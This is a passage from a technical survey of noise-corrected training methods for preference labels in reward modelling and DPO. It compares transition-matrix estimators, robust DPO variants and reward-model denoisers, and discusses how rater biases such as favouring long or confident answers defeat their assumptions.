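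The method trains a classifier on the noisy labels and collects the items on which its confidence passes the threshold. A second network learns from these items how the Bayes-optimal label turns into the recorded one, so it can predict a transition matrix for any item. Forward correction then uses the predicted matrices to train a classifier on the whole dataset. The method assumes that the threshold is correct and that errors follow the same pattern in the uncollected items as in the collected ones.

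Yang and colleagues simulated flip rates of up to 0.6 in their experiments, which requires a threshold of 0.80. To avoid laborious tuning, they set the limit ρ_max to only 0.3, which gives a threshold of 0.65. The method still worked well, reaching 72.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong, compared with 65.9% for the part-based method and 58.6% without correction. Having ten classes probably helped, because a single wrong label seldom gets 65% of the votes when errors are spread over nine of them.

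With only two answers, the same shortcut can push the model toward certainty in the wrong one. Suppose 70% of raters choose a persuasive wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.65, the method records that answer as the clean winner. The second network then learns to treat the 30% of raters who chose correctly as errors, and sets ρ₁ to 0.3 for pairs like this. Given that rate, forward correction can match the observed 70% only with p = 1. Ordinary training would have stopped at 70%, a reward lead of 0.85, but the corrected loss keeps increasing the lead.

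A higher limit avoids this mistake. With ρ_max at 0.7, the threshold is 0.85 and the method excludes the persuasive pair. But it would then learn its matrices only from very one-sided comparisons, whose error patterns may be a poor guide to errors in the rest.

Treating the Bayes-optimal label as the true label also removes real differences in taste. If 60% of informed users want the long answer about necklaces and 40% want the short one, the Bayes-optimal label is "long" and the labels from the 40% count as flips. Correcting these flips would teach the reward model that everyone wants the long answer.

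Berthon and colleagues avoid guessing which labels are clean by requiring a confidence score with each one. The score r is the probability that the recorded label is correct. For an item recorded as 1, Bayes' theorem gives

1 − ρ₁(x) = r × (observed probability of 1) / (true probability of 1)

The true probability is unknown, so Berthon and colleagues estimate it iteratively. They first set the ratio of the two probabilities to one, train for one pass over the data, recalculate the ratio from the model's new predictions, and repeat. The score on an item recorded as 1 contains no direct information about ρ₀ for that item, so they use an average from the items recorded as 0. They also assume that an item affects how often people err but not which wrong label they choose, which is always true when there are only two labels.

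Some raters record how strongly they prefer an answer, but these ratings can't serve as confidence scores. A rater who marks the long Great Wall answer as "much better" is confident but wrong, and the correct score for that label is zero. Berthon and colleagues suggest using a classifier's output as the score when a machine does the labelling. A classifier trained on the raters' choices would give the long answer 0.60, which measures how popular the label is rather than how likely it is to be correct. Confidence scores for preference pairs would have to come from people or tools that can check the answers.

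Selecting confident predictions distorts the data even when those predictions are right. In a simulation, Berthon and colleagues arranged three classes in concentric rings and made labels near the top more likely to be wrong, with an average error rate of 40%. They repeatedly trained a network on the points it already fitted best. After ten rounds, the half of the data with the smallest loss came mostly from the clean region, so the network trained on few points from the region where labels were most often wrong. With preference data, the same procedure would tend to drop the hard comparisons.

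### Learning from similar items

Another group of methods combines information from similar items. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, cite psychological evidence that people tend to give items of similar appearance the same label, and infer that they mislabel them in similar ways too. They first collect confident examples by the threshold method just described and train a network to predict T(x). The training loss includes a penalty that grows with

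‖T(xᵢ) − T(xⱼ)‖²

for neighbouring items xᵢ and xⱼ with the same recorded label. A further term handles neighbours with different labels. The penalty stops the matrices from changing abruptly between similar items. Cheng and colleagues tested this on images of digits, everyday objects, clothing and food.

The assumption that similar pairs have similar error rates probably holds for preference raters, and for that reason it can't expose directional error. Suppose a dataset has a hundred pairs like the Great Wall one, each with a long, confident falsehood and a short correct answer, and raters choose the long answer 60% of the time on every pair. This could mean that raters never err and 60% of people rightly prefer the long answer, or that the short answer is always better and raters err 60% of the time (ρ₀ = 0.60). Both explanations fit the labels and give all hundred pairs the same matrix,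 so the penalty is zero either way. Neighbouring pairs appear to confirm the raters' choice because raters make the same mistake on them.

Cheng and colleagues say that infinite data should uniquely determine a smooth T(x). However, a constant matrix is as smooth as possible, and even a constant matrix can be impossible to recover without anchor points or a similar condition. In practice, their method relies on confident examples to determine T(x), and these can have the wrong label on pairs that most raters get wrong. Smoothness is more useful when some reliable labels are available. If a fact-checker examined ten of the hundred pairs and found the short answer correct each time, it would be reasonable to apply the flip rates from those ten to the other ninety.

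*Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) treats neighbours as substitutes for extra raters. It assumes that an item and its two nearest neighbours have the same true label, so their three recorded labels can stand in for three labels on one item. Let π be the share of items whose true label is 1. If the flip rates are constant and errors are independent, the chances that one, two or three of these labels are all 1 are

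P(1) = π(1 − ρ₁) + (1 − π)ρ₀

P(1, 1) = π(1 − ρ₁)² + (1 − π)ρ₀²

P(1, 1, 1) = π(1 − ρ₁)³ + (1 − π)ρ₀³

These three equations have three unknowns, so a developer can estimate the error rates from one label per item. The method requires neither anchor points nor knowledge of which label a group of neighbours shares.

The neighbour-based method assumes that similar examples have the same correct label. This is usually true of photographs, but similar preference pairs can have different winners. Two pairs about the Great Wall may use nearly the same words, yet the long answer may be right in one and wrong in the other. Even if neighbours do share a winner, they may also share a persuasive error, which would make the method underestimate the error rate. A model with one flip rate likewise underestimates it when several raters are misled by the same answer.

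Lin (2025), in *Improving the Instance-Dependent Transition Matrix Estimation by Exploiting Self-Supervised Learning*, uses a network that learns without labels to look for information about clean labels in the items themselves. The closest equivalent for preference pairs is a pretrained language model, which may already encode the fact that the Great Wall is not visible from the Moon. On factual questions, this provides evidence separate from the raters' votes. It helps less where the better answer depends on what users want, and the model may have learned some of the same misconceptions as the raters.

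### Causal models

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model*, use unlabelled structure differently. They assume that the true label causes the item. For example, a house number determines the digits on a sign, and a camera photographs the sign in particular lighting. An annotator sees the photograph and may misread it. If the data arose this way, the images should fall into groups that correspond to the true digits, whatever the annotators wrote.

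Their method trains a network to reconstruct each image from a guessed label and a description of everything else, such as style and lighting. The guessed label is at first only a group number, so the method matches groups to digits using examples whose recorded labels look reliable. Yao and colleagues recognise that in some datasets the item causes the label instead.

Preference pairs are mostly of that second kind. Which answer is better depends on the content of the answers, the facts and the user, so grouping the texts may not separate better answers from worse ones. An exception is a dataset whose makers told a model to write one good answer and one worse one, as in the experiment with legal documents. The intended quality did cause the text there, but it also affected the length, so grouping those documents could easily have separated them by length instead of quality.

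*Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2024) divides each item into a part that determines the true label and a noise-sensitive part. It proves that a causal version of the transition matrix is identifiable if one can recover the noise-sensitive part. For a preference pair, the content of the answers might belong to the first part and a confident tone to the second. But length belongs to both, since a longer answer can be more useful but also mislead. To train the model, Li and colleagues treat confident noisy labels as true, so a falsehood that most raters prefer can enter the training data as a correct example.

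### One flip rate per item

Aydın, De Vos and Bertrand (2026), in *Resurfacing the Instance-only Dependent Label Noise Model through Loss Correction*, assume that each item has a single flip rate f(x), whichever label is true. They correct the loss item by item and show that minimising the corrected loss on noisy labels is equivalent to minimising the ordinary loss on clean ones, provided the ordinary loss is suitable, such as cross-entropy. Estimating one number per item is easier than estimating a matrix, and they offer several ways to do it that need few resources. They tested the method on images, audio and tabular data.

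This model suits preference pairs better in one respect, because a single flip rate stays the same when the two answers are swapped. But like the model of Xu and colleagues, it excludes directional error. It also leaves two unknowns for each observed probability, so estimating the flip rate requires other information. For difficulty error, the correction mainly restores the size of the reward gaps and helps when data are limited, since raters already choose the right answer more often than not.

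Menon and colleagues describe a case that doesn't require estimating f(x). If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, as in a simple Bradley–Terry model, the true probability rises with the difference between the two responses' sums. If the flip rates also meet their condition for preserving the order of pairs, the observed probability rises with the same difference, though along an unknown curve. The Isotron algorithm can learn the weights and the curve together. This recovers the winner of each pair and the order of pairs from weak to strong preference, but not the size of the rewards. If raters favor longer responses, the condition can fail, and the learned weight on length will include that bias.

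### When even the exact rates fail

Researchers have usually blamed the disappointing results of these corrections on poor estimates of T. Feng and colleagues tested this by using the exact matrix in forward correction. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Test accuracy at first rose above that of uncorrected training, then collapsed. After prolonged training, the correction gave no benefit.

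Their explanation is memorisation. Forward correction finds the right model when there are enough labels to reveal each item's true probabilities, but a large network can fit its training labels one at a time. Suppose a pair has a single label, a recorded 1. The loss is smallest when q is largest, and

q = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₁ − ρ₀)p

As long as the two flip rates sum to less than one, q is largest at p = 1, so a recorded 1 leads to p = 1, and a recorded 0 similarly leads to p = 0. Given enough passes over the data, the network therefore ends up predicting every recorded label with certainty, as it would without correction. The correction does reduce the effect of a suspicious label at first, as in the example where a vote for *b* had a seventh of its usual effect, and this helps to explain the early peak.

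Feng and colleagues also prove that a noisy label carries less information than a clean one, so the network can learn less from it before it starts to memorise. The corrected model's accuracy rose steadily as they increased the number of labels per image from one to ten.

Another remedy is to limit what the network can memorise. Feng and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on top of a fixed, pretrained image model, and the correction kept its advantage, especially at high noise. When they combined this with a technique that blends training images together, accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a noise ratio of 90% was 82.5%, against 42.9% for ordinary forward correction. The restriction lowers accuracy when the pretrained features don't suit the task. On a million clothing photographs with real labelling errors, the restricted model scored 61.9% and ordinary forward correction 69.8%.

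The collapse probably does not carry over to a reward model trained for about one pass over the data, as is common, because such a model has little opportunity to memorise individual labels. This is consistent with the experiments with random flips, in which the small network trained on each pair of digits a hundred times lost far more accuracy than the large reward models did. But Feng and colleagues did not test reward models, and the risk returns if a developer trains for many passes or on a small dataset.

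Avoiding the collapse does not guarantee a large gain. Feng and colleagues prove that, even in the ideal case, forward correction improves accuracy only on items where the noise has changed which label is more probable. Difficulty error with flip rates below one half produces no such pairs, so the correction improves only the predicted probabilities. Directional error does produce them, but correcting such a pair requires both of its flip rates, which are hard for the estimators to recover.

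Training for only a single pass over the data also does not protect against a bias that raters share. A model has to train on one careless click many times to memorise it. But if raters prefer confident falsehoods in thousands of different pairs, a single pass contains thousands of examples of the same mistake, and the model can learn it as a general rule.

### How well the assumptions fit preference pairs

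Most of the experiments described here used images, and some used film reviews, news texts, audio or tabular data. The labels in those tasks usually describe a single item, such as the digit an image shows. A preference label compares two items, and the way one of them is written may lead the rater to choose wrongly.

| Method | Main assumption | Data needed besides noisy labels | Fit to preference pairs |
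|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor points | Constant flip rates; some items have certain labels | None if the classifier finds the anchors | Poor: applies the rate of the most one-sided pairs to all |
| Selective classification | Constant flip rates; a nearly pure group exists for each class | None | Poor: measures easy pairs more precisely |
| Part-dependent matrices | An item's matrix mixes those of its parts | Several anchor points per class | Possible, with checked pairs in which the less persuasive answer is better |
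| Bayes-optimal labels | A known limit on flip rates; errors follow the same pattern in confident and other items | The limit | Fails on majority-wrong pairs if the limit is too low |
| Confidence scores | Each score is the probability that the label is correct | Scores and anchor points | Good only if the scores come from checking the answers |
| Smoothness | Similar items have similar matrices | Clean examples, usually inferred from confidence | Plausible, but cannot reveal a shared error |
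| Clusterability | An item and its two nearest neighbours share a true label; constant flip rates | Features that place such items together | Doubtful: similar pairs can have different winners |
| Causal model with label as cause | The true label shapes the item | Examples with reliable labels | Poor, except for answers written to a set quality |
| Causal model with a noise-sensitive part | One can separate what determines the label from what misleads | Examples with reliable labels | Doubtful: length can do both |
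| Instance-only noise | Both flip rates are equal for each item | Some way to fix the rate | Good for difficulty error; excludes directional error |

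## Do noise-corrected training methods work on preference data?

Noise-corrected training can recover much of the accuracy lost to flipped labels if the experimenter flips them roughly as the method assumes. The gains on unaltered labels are smaller and harder to interpret. Researchers have seldom tested these methods against errors that favour one kind of answer.

### One flip rate for every pair

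The simplest methods assume that raters flip every label with the same probability, ε. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, mixes the losses for the recorded label and its opposite:

cDPO loss = (1 − ε) × loss for the recorded label + ε × loss for the opposite label

cDPO is a form of label smoothing, a common way to keep classifiers from becoming overconfident. Let p be the model's current probability for the recorded winner. In ordinary DPO, a label pushes the two rewards apart with a force proportional to 1 − p, which shrinks as p approaches 1. In cDPO, the force is proportional to 1 − p − ε. It reaches zero at p = 1 − ε and reverses above that, so a label can't push p past 1 − ε.

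Smoothing limits the damage from one wrong label, but it does not correct for the flips. Suppose *a* is certainly better than *b* and raters flip 30% of labels. Ordinary DPO would converge to a probability of 0.70 for *a*. With ε set to the correct 0.3, cDPO's target probability for *a* is 0.70 when the label favors *a* and 0.30 when it favors *b*, so it converges to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. This shrinks the reward gap from 0.85 to 0.32, although the true gap is far larger than either.

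To remove this bias, Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the opposite loss instead of adding it:

rDPO loss = [(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded label − ε × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε)

This is backward correction with equal flip rates. The force becomes 1 − p + ε/(1 − 2ε), which at 30% flips is 0.75 more than in ordinary DPO, however certain the model already is. If a pair has many labels, those for *a* and *b* largely cancel, and the average force towards *a* is the same as with clean labels. Most pairs have only one label, so labels have to cancel across similar pairs instead.

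Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the reward lost through imperfect training is at most proportional to √(d/n) / (1 − 2ε), where d is the number of parameters, n is the number of pairs, and ε is the fraction of labels that are flipped. At 40% flips, the noise multiplies this bound by 5, and it takes 25 times as many pairs to make up for that. The proof covers a simple family of models, requires the starting model's answers to be varied enough, and assumes ε is known. In practice, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tune ε by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts held-out labels. If those labels come from the same raters, this can favor a model that reproduces the raters' shared errors.

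Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, also assume a single rate, arguing that class-conditional noise is equivalent because one can swap the answers. They object that DPO pushes hardest on the labels that most contradict the model, which are often the wrong ones. Their loss uses the force

[4α / (1 + α)²] × (1 − p)(1 + αp)

where the developer chooses α. With α = 10, the force is greatest at p = 0.45 and falls to about a third of its peak as p approaches zero.

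ROPO alternates this training with filtering. It removes the pairs with the highest loss, up to a share the developer sets, then samples new answers to make up for the lost prompts. Liang and colleagues prove that ordinary DPO makes a poor filter. If raters flip 30% of labels and the real preferences are only 60–40, a partly trained model must be within 4 percentage points of its final predictions to guarantee that a correct label has a lower loss than a flipped one. In experiments with 7-billion-parameter models, ROPO's win rate fell by at most 4% when Liang and colleagues flipped 40% of labels at random.

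On pairs that mislead most raters, the model learns to predict the popular answer, so filtering by loss would discard the correct labels first. Cleanlab would flag them for the same reason.

### A separate flip rate for each pair

FA-DPO, the method of Xu and colleagues, lets the flip rate vary. It applies forward correction to each pair, using that pair's own rate f(x):

FA-DPO loss = −log[(1 − f(x))p + f(x)(1 − p)]

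The table compares how strongly a single label pushes the model toward the recorded winner under each loss, assuming a flip rate of 30% and, for ROPO, α = 10. A negative number means the label pushes the model away from the recorded winner.

| Loss | p = 0.01 | p = 0.12 | p = 0.50 | p = 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| cDPO | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.20 | −0.18 |
| rDPO | 1.74 | 1.63 | 1.25 | 0.87 |
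| ROPO | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| FA-DPO | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

Under FA-DPO, a label that strongly contradicts the model has almost no effect on training. When the flip rate is one half, labels have no effect, and when it is higher, training favours the response labelled as worse.

A logistic model supplies the flip rate:

f(x) = σ(ω · h(x) + ω₀)

Here h(x) is a list of features and ω contains their weights. Xu and colleagues use the average and absolute difference of the two answers' lengths, log-probabilities under the language model, and DPO rewards. They reason that improbable text is hard to read and that answers with similar rewards are hard to compare.

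Neither the flip rates nor the true preferences are known at the start, so the method learns them in turn:

1. Early in training, before the language model has had time to memorise wrong labels, use its predictions to fit the flip model.
2. Hold the flip rates fixed and train the language model on some batches with the corrected loss.
3. Hold the language model fixed and update the flip model on some batches.
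4. Repeat the second and third steps until the end of a single pass over the data.

FA-DPO can't represent a rater preference for longer answers, because all six of its features have the same value whichever answer is better. Two pairs could match on all six even though the long answer is false in the first, where 60% of raters choose it, and right in the second, where 98% do. A bias towards length explains both results, with flip rates of 0.60 and 0.02, but FA-DPO has to give both pairs the same rate. If that rate is 0.02, the false answer still ranks higher in the first pair, and raising it to 0.60 corrects that pair but reverses the raters' correct choice in the second.

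A signed feature, such as the winner's length minus the loser's, could represent the bias. But the labels alone would not show how much of the raters' preference for longer responses to attribute to the flip rate and how much to the reward.

Xu and colleagues prove two main theorems, each of which assumes that one of the two models is already correct. The first shows that minimising the corrected loss gives the same result as training on clean labels if the flip rates are correct and none is exactly one half. The second shows that the flip model's weights converge quickly to their correct values if the reward model or language model predicts the true preferences exactly. Neither theorem shows that the alternating updates will make both models correct when both start out wrong.

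### Results for FA-DPO

In the experiments, the artificial noise closely resembled the noise that FA-DPO assumes. Xu and colleagues built another logistic flip model on the same features, starting from random weights, and reversed the label of every pair whose flip probability exceeded 0.8. They adjusted this model until it selected the share of pairs they wanted. To create some mismatch, they gave FA-DPO only the length features in the experiments with added flips.

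They trained a language model with one billion parameters on two datasets. In HH_Golden, a variant of HH-RLHF, the chosen and rejected answers differ so much that nearly every method separates them when the labels are clean. Accuracy is agreement with unflipped test labels, and the win rate compares the trained model's answers with the starting model's, as judged by DeepSeek-V3:

| Method and share of labels flipped | UltraFeedback accuracy | UltraFeedback win rate | HH_Golden accuracy | HH_Golden win rate |
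|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, none | 68.2% | 67.0% | 98.9% | 87.0% |
| FA-DPO, none | 73.1% | 66.9% | 99.6% | 88.7% |
| DPO, 40% | 51.9% | 64.4% | 58.6% | 26.9% |
| Best other method, 40% | 54.1% | 67.3% | 62.0% | 54.1% |
| FA-DPO, 40% | 70.8% | 69.8% | 98.8% | 78.6% |

With 40% flips, FA-DPO is far ahead in accuracy on both datasets. On UltraFeedback, it leads DPO by 19 points in accuracy but by only about 5 points in win rate, and its win rate is only 2.6 points above that of the best other method. Without added flips, FA-DPO is more accurate than DPO on UltraFeedback, but its win rate is no higher. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 40% flips, FA-DPO's lead over DPO was larger in win rate, at about 12 points (68.5% against 56.1%), but smaller in accuracy, at about 14 points (78.9% against 65.0%).

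Correcting for the wrong kind of noise can reduce accuracy. On UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped, rDPO had an accuracy of 47.7%, lower than uncorrected DPO.

The way Xu and colleagues flipped labels helps to explain FA-DPO's success. They flipped every label in one region of the data and left the rest untouched, whereas a real rater who often errs on some kind of pair is still sometimes right. The language model could learn correct preferences from the untouched pairs, and the flip model could then locate the region where the labels contradicted them. A larger region is easier to find, which may be why FA-DPO did better on UltraFeedback with 40% flips than with 10% (70.8% against 67.2%). Fitting the flip model early was also important. On HH_Golden with 20% flips, accuracy was 97% to 99% with this first step and 77% to 85% without it.

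The same reasoning could erase a real preference. Suppose users usually want the more detailed answer, but prefer the brief one when the detailed one is several times as long. Their choices on those pairs would contradict what the model had learned from other pairs, and FA-DPO might reverse those choices.

### Overestimating the flip rate

A developer who can't estimate the flip rate might prefer a method that tolerates too high a guess. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* offers one, with the loss

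loss = −log[(e^Δ + a) / (e^Δ + 1)], where a = ε / (1 − ε)

Here Δ is the reward of the recorded winner minus that of the loser. The paper calls the reward-model version URM and the DPO version UDPO. The loss differs from forward correction with a single flip rate only by a constant, so it has the same gradient as FA-DPO when every pair has that rate.

The paper proves that the loss still leads to the correct solution if the assumed flip rate is higher than the true one. This also holds when flip rates vary, as long as the assumed rate is below one half and no lower than the highest true rate. But the proof relies heavily on the assumption that one answer in each pair is certainly better. The paper recommends a = 0.8 for a rescaled version of the loss, which corresponds to a flip rate of 44%. At that rate, the corrected model can only explain votes between 44% and 56%, so it treats any larger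 majority as certainty. It would turn the 60–40 split over necklaces into a unanimous preference for the long answer, and the 60% vote for the false claim about the Great Wall into a unanimous preference for that claim.

In the main experiments, GPT-5 compared each trained model's answers with those of its starting model. The table shows win rates for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF (HH) and on summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR):

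| Method | HH, original labels | HH, 40% more flips | TL;DR, original labels | TL;DR, 40% more flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4% | 69.8% | 72.2% | 56.1% |
| IPO | 85.6% | 80.0% | 86.5% | 69.3% |
| rDPO | 88.0% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 77.3% |
| Dr. DPO | 88.2% | 81.6% | 86.8% | 82.9% |
| UDPO | 90.8% | 85.6% | 86.3% | 77.2% |

UDPO beats DPO in every comparison, but not always because it finds errors. IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared loss, does not estimate the flip rate, yet it gains 14 points over DPO on the original TL;DR labels, about as much as UDPO does. The experimenters trained each model for three passes over the data, so some of the gain over DPO may come from less overfitting. They also tuned the robust methods' settings at each noise level, whereas DPO had no such setting to tune.

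Three human judges also rated UDPO above DPO, with win rates of 67.6% and 62.6%, in a test on 100 prompts with a smaller model and 40% added flips. With GPT-5 as the judge, the win rates were 71% for UDPO and 62% for DPO. The five-point gap in the human judgments is weak evidence with so few prompts.

In another test, the experimenters made flips more likely when a reward model gave the two answers similar scores. No flip rate exceeded one half before they rescaled the rates to the desired average, so this noise is close to difficulty error. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 40% flips, UDPO's win rate was 68.0%, against 63.7% for rDPO and 56.4% for DPO. DPO's win rate was 58.2% with random flips at the same rate, so the two types of noise did similar harm to ordinary training, as the theory of equal flip rates would suggest. UDPO's win rate differed more, at 73.0% with random flips and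 68.0% with difficulty-based flips.

*RE-PO* instead uses expectation–maximisation, the method behind the Dawid–Skene model. For each label, one can calculate the probability that it is correct from the model's prediction and the flip rate:

probability that the label is correct = (1 − f)p / [(1 − f)p + f(1 − p)]

With f = 0.3 and p = 0.12, the probability that the recorded label is correct is 0.24. Expectation–maximisation then trains on the recorded label with weight 0.24 and on its opposite with weight 0.76, and updates these probabilities as the model improves. The resulting force is 0.24 − 0.12 = 0.12, the same as in forward correction. The method therefore reaches the same solution, but it adds no information about which raters are wrong.

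The correction can also be applied during reinforcement learning. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) scores several answers to the same prompt and makes those above the group's average more likely. Suppose the reward is pass or fail, and that true passes are recorded as fails at a constant rate ρ₁ and true fails as passes at a constant rate ρ₀. The average recorded reward for an answer is then ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₁ − ρ₀) times its true value. Subtracting the group average removes ρ₀, and dividing by 1 − ρ₁ − ρ₀ restores the true differences. This correction scales every difference by the same factor, so it can't help if long answers receive more false passes than short ones.

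### Dropping labels that disagree with similar answers

SelectiveRM and CleanRM rely on labels for single answers, such as good or bad, rather than comparisons. Both use optimal transport, which measures how far apart two sets of points are by matching them so that the total distance between matched points is as small as possible.

In SelectiveRM, which *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* introduces, the two sets are the recorded labels and the reward model's predictions. Matching the label of answer i with the prediction for answer j costs

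cost(i, j) = ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² + ℓ(rᵢ, r̂ⱼ)

The first term is small if the two answers have similar content, as measured by a pretrained language model, and the second is small if label and prediction agree. SelectiveRM matches only a share κ of the data, leaving out the matches with the largest sum of the two terms. This sum is large for an answer that is labelled as bad but resembles answers the model rates highly, because the method has to match it either with a similar answer whose prediction disagrees with the label or with an answer whose content is different. The reward model trains only on the matched labels. The experiments suggest setting κ to about one minus the noise rate.

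The paper proves that a model's error against the true labels is at most the matching cost plus a term for the remaining noise. The partial version of this bound covers only the answers that SelectiveRM keeps. It is tighter if the kept answers have fewer wrong labels than the rest, and the paper argues that they should, because filtering removes labels that disagree with similar answers. The proof requires a loss that obeys the triangle inequality, and the usual squared error and cross-entropy losses do not.

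For the experiments, the team turned the scores in three datasets into good and bad labels, flipped some of the training labels and left the test labels alone. Performance is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best other method | SelectiveRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.087 | 0.275 | 0.308 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.395 | 0.456 | 0.461 |
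| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.642 | 0.752 | 0.772 |

The method improves substantially on ordinary training but only slightly on the best alternative. When the team used the PKU-SafeRLHF reward models to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, the Qwen model's scores on three safety tests rose by 2% to 24%.

All of these methods trained a small network on features from an existing reward model. These features already carried information about human preferences, which makes similar answers easier to recognise. The paper acknowledges that the method depends on clean labels agreeing with the labels of similar answers more than wrong labels do, and that noise resembling a systematic pattern could break this assumption. Length bias is such a pattern, because it can make the correct labels the ones that differ from those of similar answers.

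### Learning both flip rates from clean labels

CleanRM, the method of Pan and colleagues, avoids this dependence on the majority by using a small set of clean labels. A network estimates both flip rates for each answer and uses them to turn the recorded label r into an estimate of the true one:

recovered label = (r − ρ₀(x)) / (1 − ρ₁(x) − ρ₀(x))

CleanRM adjusts the network so that the recovered labels and the content of the answers jointly match the clean set as closely as possible. It then trains the reward model with the backward-corrected loss.

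This is the only method here designed to estimate two unequal error rates, which are needed to model directional error. Suppose ρ₁ is 0.02 and ρ₀ is 0.60 for a group of false but confident answers. The correction changes a recorded 1 to 1.05 and a recorded 0 to −1.58. When 60% of the recorded labels are 1, the corrected labels average zero, which is correct because all the answers are bad.

The recovered labels are right only on average, which weakens one of the paper's theorems. Pan and colleagues prove that the estimated rates approach the true ones under three conditions: the distribution of recovered labels approaches that of the clean labels, the two rates always sum to less than one by some margin, and the true preferences are locally identifiable. But the correction never moves a recorded 1 below 1 or a recorded 0 above 0. If an answer could receive either label, the recovered values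 therefore match clean labels of 0 and 1 only when both estimated rates are zero. Taken literally, the first condition fails whenever there is noise to correct. The other main theorem is sound, but it shows only that the corrected loss is unbiased if the rates are correct.

Each clean label also helps to estimate only one of the two error rates the method needs. A clean example of a bad answer helps to estimate ρ₀ for similar answers, but not ρ₁. To estimate both rates, the developer needs clean examples of good and bad answers that mislead raters in the same way.

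The experimental support is better. Pan and colleagues kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the rest, at a rate set for each answer from a reward model's predictions. On HelpSteer, CleanRM's R² was 0.343, compared with 0.291 for the best competitor and −0.187 for ordinary training. The corresponding values were 0.483, 0.470 and 0.383 on UltraFeedback, and 0.803, 0.771 and 0.652 on PKU-SafeRLHF. However, several methods had a smaller average absolute error than CleanRM.

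Using one noise rate for all answers, instead of letting it vary, reduced R² on HelpSteer from 0.343 to 0.100. Replacing backward with forward correction reduced it from 0.343 to 0.232, whereas Patrini and colleagues found that forward correction did better on images and film reviews. On UltraFeedback with 20% noise, R² stayed above 0.47 when the team used only a fifth of the clean set, or about 1% of the training data.

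Pan and colleagues also used the reward models to train language models with GRPO. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the score on HarmBench, a test of responses to harmful requests, was 0.794 with CleanRM and 0.665 with ordinary training. They leave extending the method to preference pairs for future work. The clean labels in their tests were correct by construction, but a developer would have to get them from someone who does not make the raters' mistakes.

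### Where denoising fails

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tested denoising on simulated robots. A program labeled pairs of movements by comparing their true rewards, and the team then flipped 10% to 40% of the labels. The main method they tested, RIME, keeps labels that agree with its reward model's predictions and reverses those that strongly contradict them.

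In several settings, RIME performed much better with random flips than with flips tied to features. On a task where a two-legged robot called HalfCheetah has to run, RIME's average final score was 309 with 40% random flips. The score was 2 when the flipped labels were on the pairs to which the reward model gave the closest ratings, and almost zero when the choice of pairs also depended on how similar the movements were. The reward model changes during training, so the pairs it rates closest change too.

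Methods without denoising often did better than RIME, which did not come first in 94% of the comparisons for HalfCheetah, 63% for Walker and 56% for a four-legged robot. The weakest of the other methods, SURF, adds labels from its own reward model, which may multiply the teacher's errors. Li and colleagues averaged most results over only five runs, which varied widely, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

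The team, like Wu, reversed every label among the closest pairs, so these tests do not show that denoising fails on the errors that arise naturally when pairs are hard to compare. A different test suggests that errors on similar pairs can do little harm. When a small vision-language model supplied the labels for a pole-balancing task, 45.8% were wrong, mostly on similar images, yet the robot learned a reasonable policy. With random flips at the same rate, training failed completely.

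The study's adversarial noise is the closest it comes to a persuasive falsehood. Li and colleagues reversed labels where RIME's reward model already leaned towards the wrong answer, so RIME had little basis for rejecting the false labels. Flipping 40% of labels this way lowered the HalfCheetah score from 309 to 26, and flipping 30% lowered the four-legged robot's score from 313 to 85. On Walker, however, adversarial flips did less harm than random ones, and the team concludes that denoising depends partly on the task.

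### What the tests measure

In most of these experiments, the researchers created the errors themselves, which lets them control the error rate but also means the noise can resemble the method's assumptions. The random flips in the ROPO tests have the single rate that ROPO assumes, and the flips in the FA-DPO tests come from a logistic model of features that FA-DPO also uses. CleanRM's flip rates depend on a reward model's output, which a network given the same answers should be able to learn. Real raters' errors need not follow any of these patterns.

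The test labels may themselves be biased. For FA-DPO, SelectiveRM and CleanRM, accuracy or R² measures how well the model recovers a dataset's original labels after the researchers have flipped some of them, so any bias in the original labels counts as correct. If the people or models that labelled the data favoured long answers, a method that removed this bias along with the artificial flips would score worse than one that removed only the flips. The SelectiveRM team defends its choice of datasets by citing Cleanlab's low error estimates, but Cleanlab can't detect a bias that its own classifier has learned.

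Win rates don't depend on the original labels, but in these papers they nearly always come from a language model's judgments. If GPT-5 has the same bias toward long or confident answers as the raters, a method that reduces that bias may lose comparisons it should win. Human judges would help only if they checked the answers carefully enough to avoid the raters' mistakes.

Training on unaltered labels is the most realistic test because the errors are real. In this test, UDPO improved on DPO, while FA-DPO did not change the win rate on UltraFeedback. Even a clear improvement would not mean that a method had identified the raters' errors, as IPO's results on TL;DR show.

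Two tests of Dr. DPO give the clearest warning about directional error. With 40% of TL;DR labels flipped at random, it gave the 3-billion-parameter Llama model its highest win rate. But it did worse than ordinary DPO when Cho and colleagues flipped labels by answer length. The models, datasets and measures differ, so the size of the reversal means little. Still, a developer who had seen only the random-flip results would have chosen Dr. DPO to deal with raters who favour answers for their length, and might have made the problem worse.

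## What happens when a model is optimised against raters' systematic errors?

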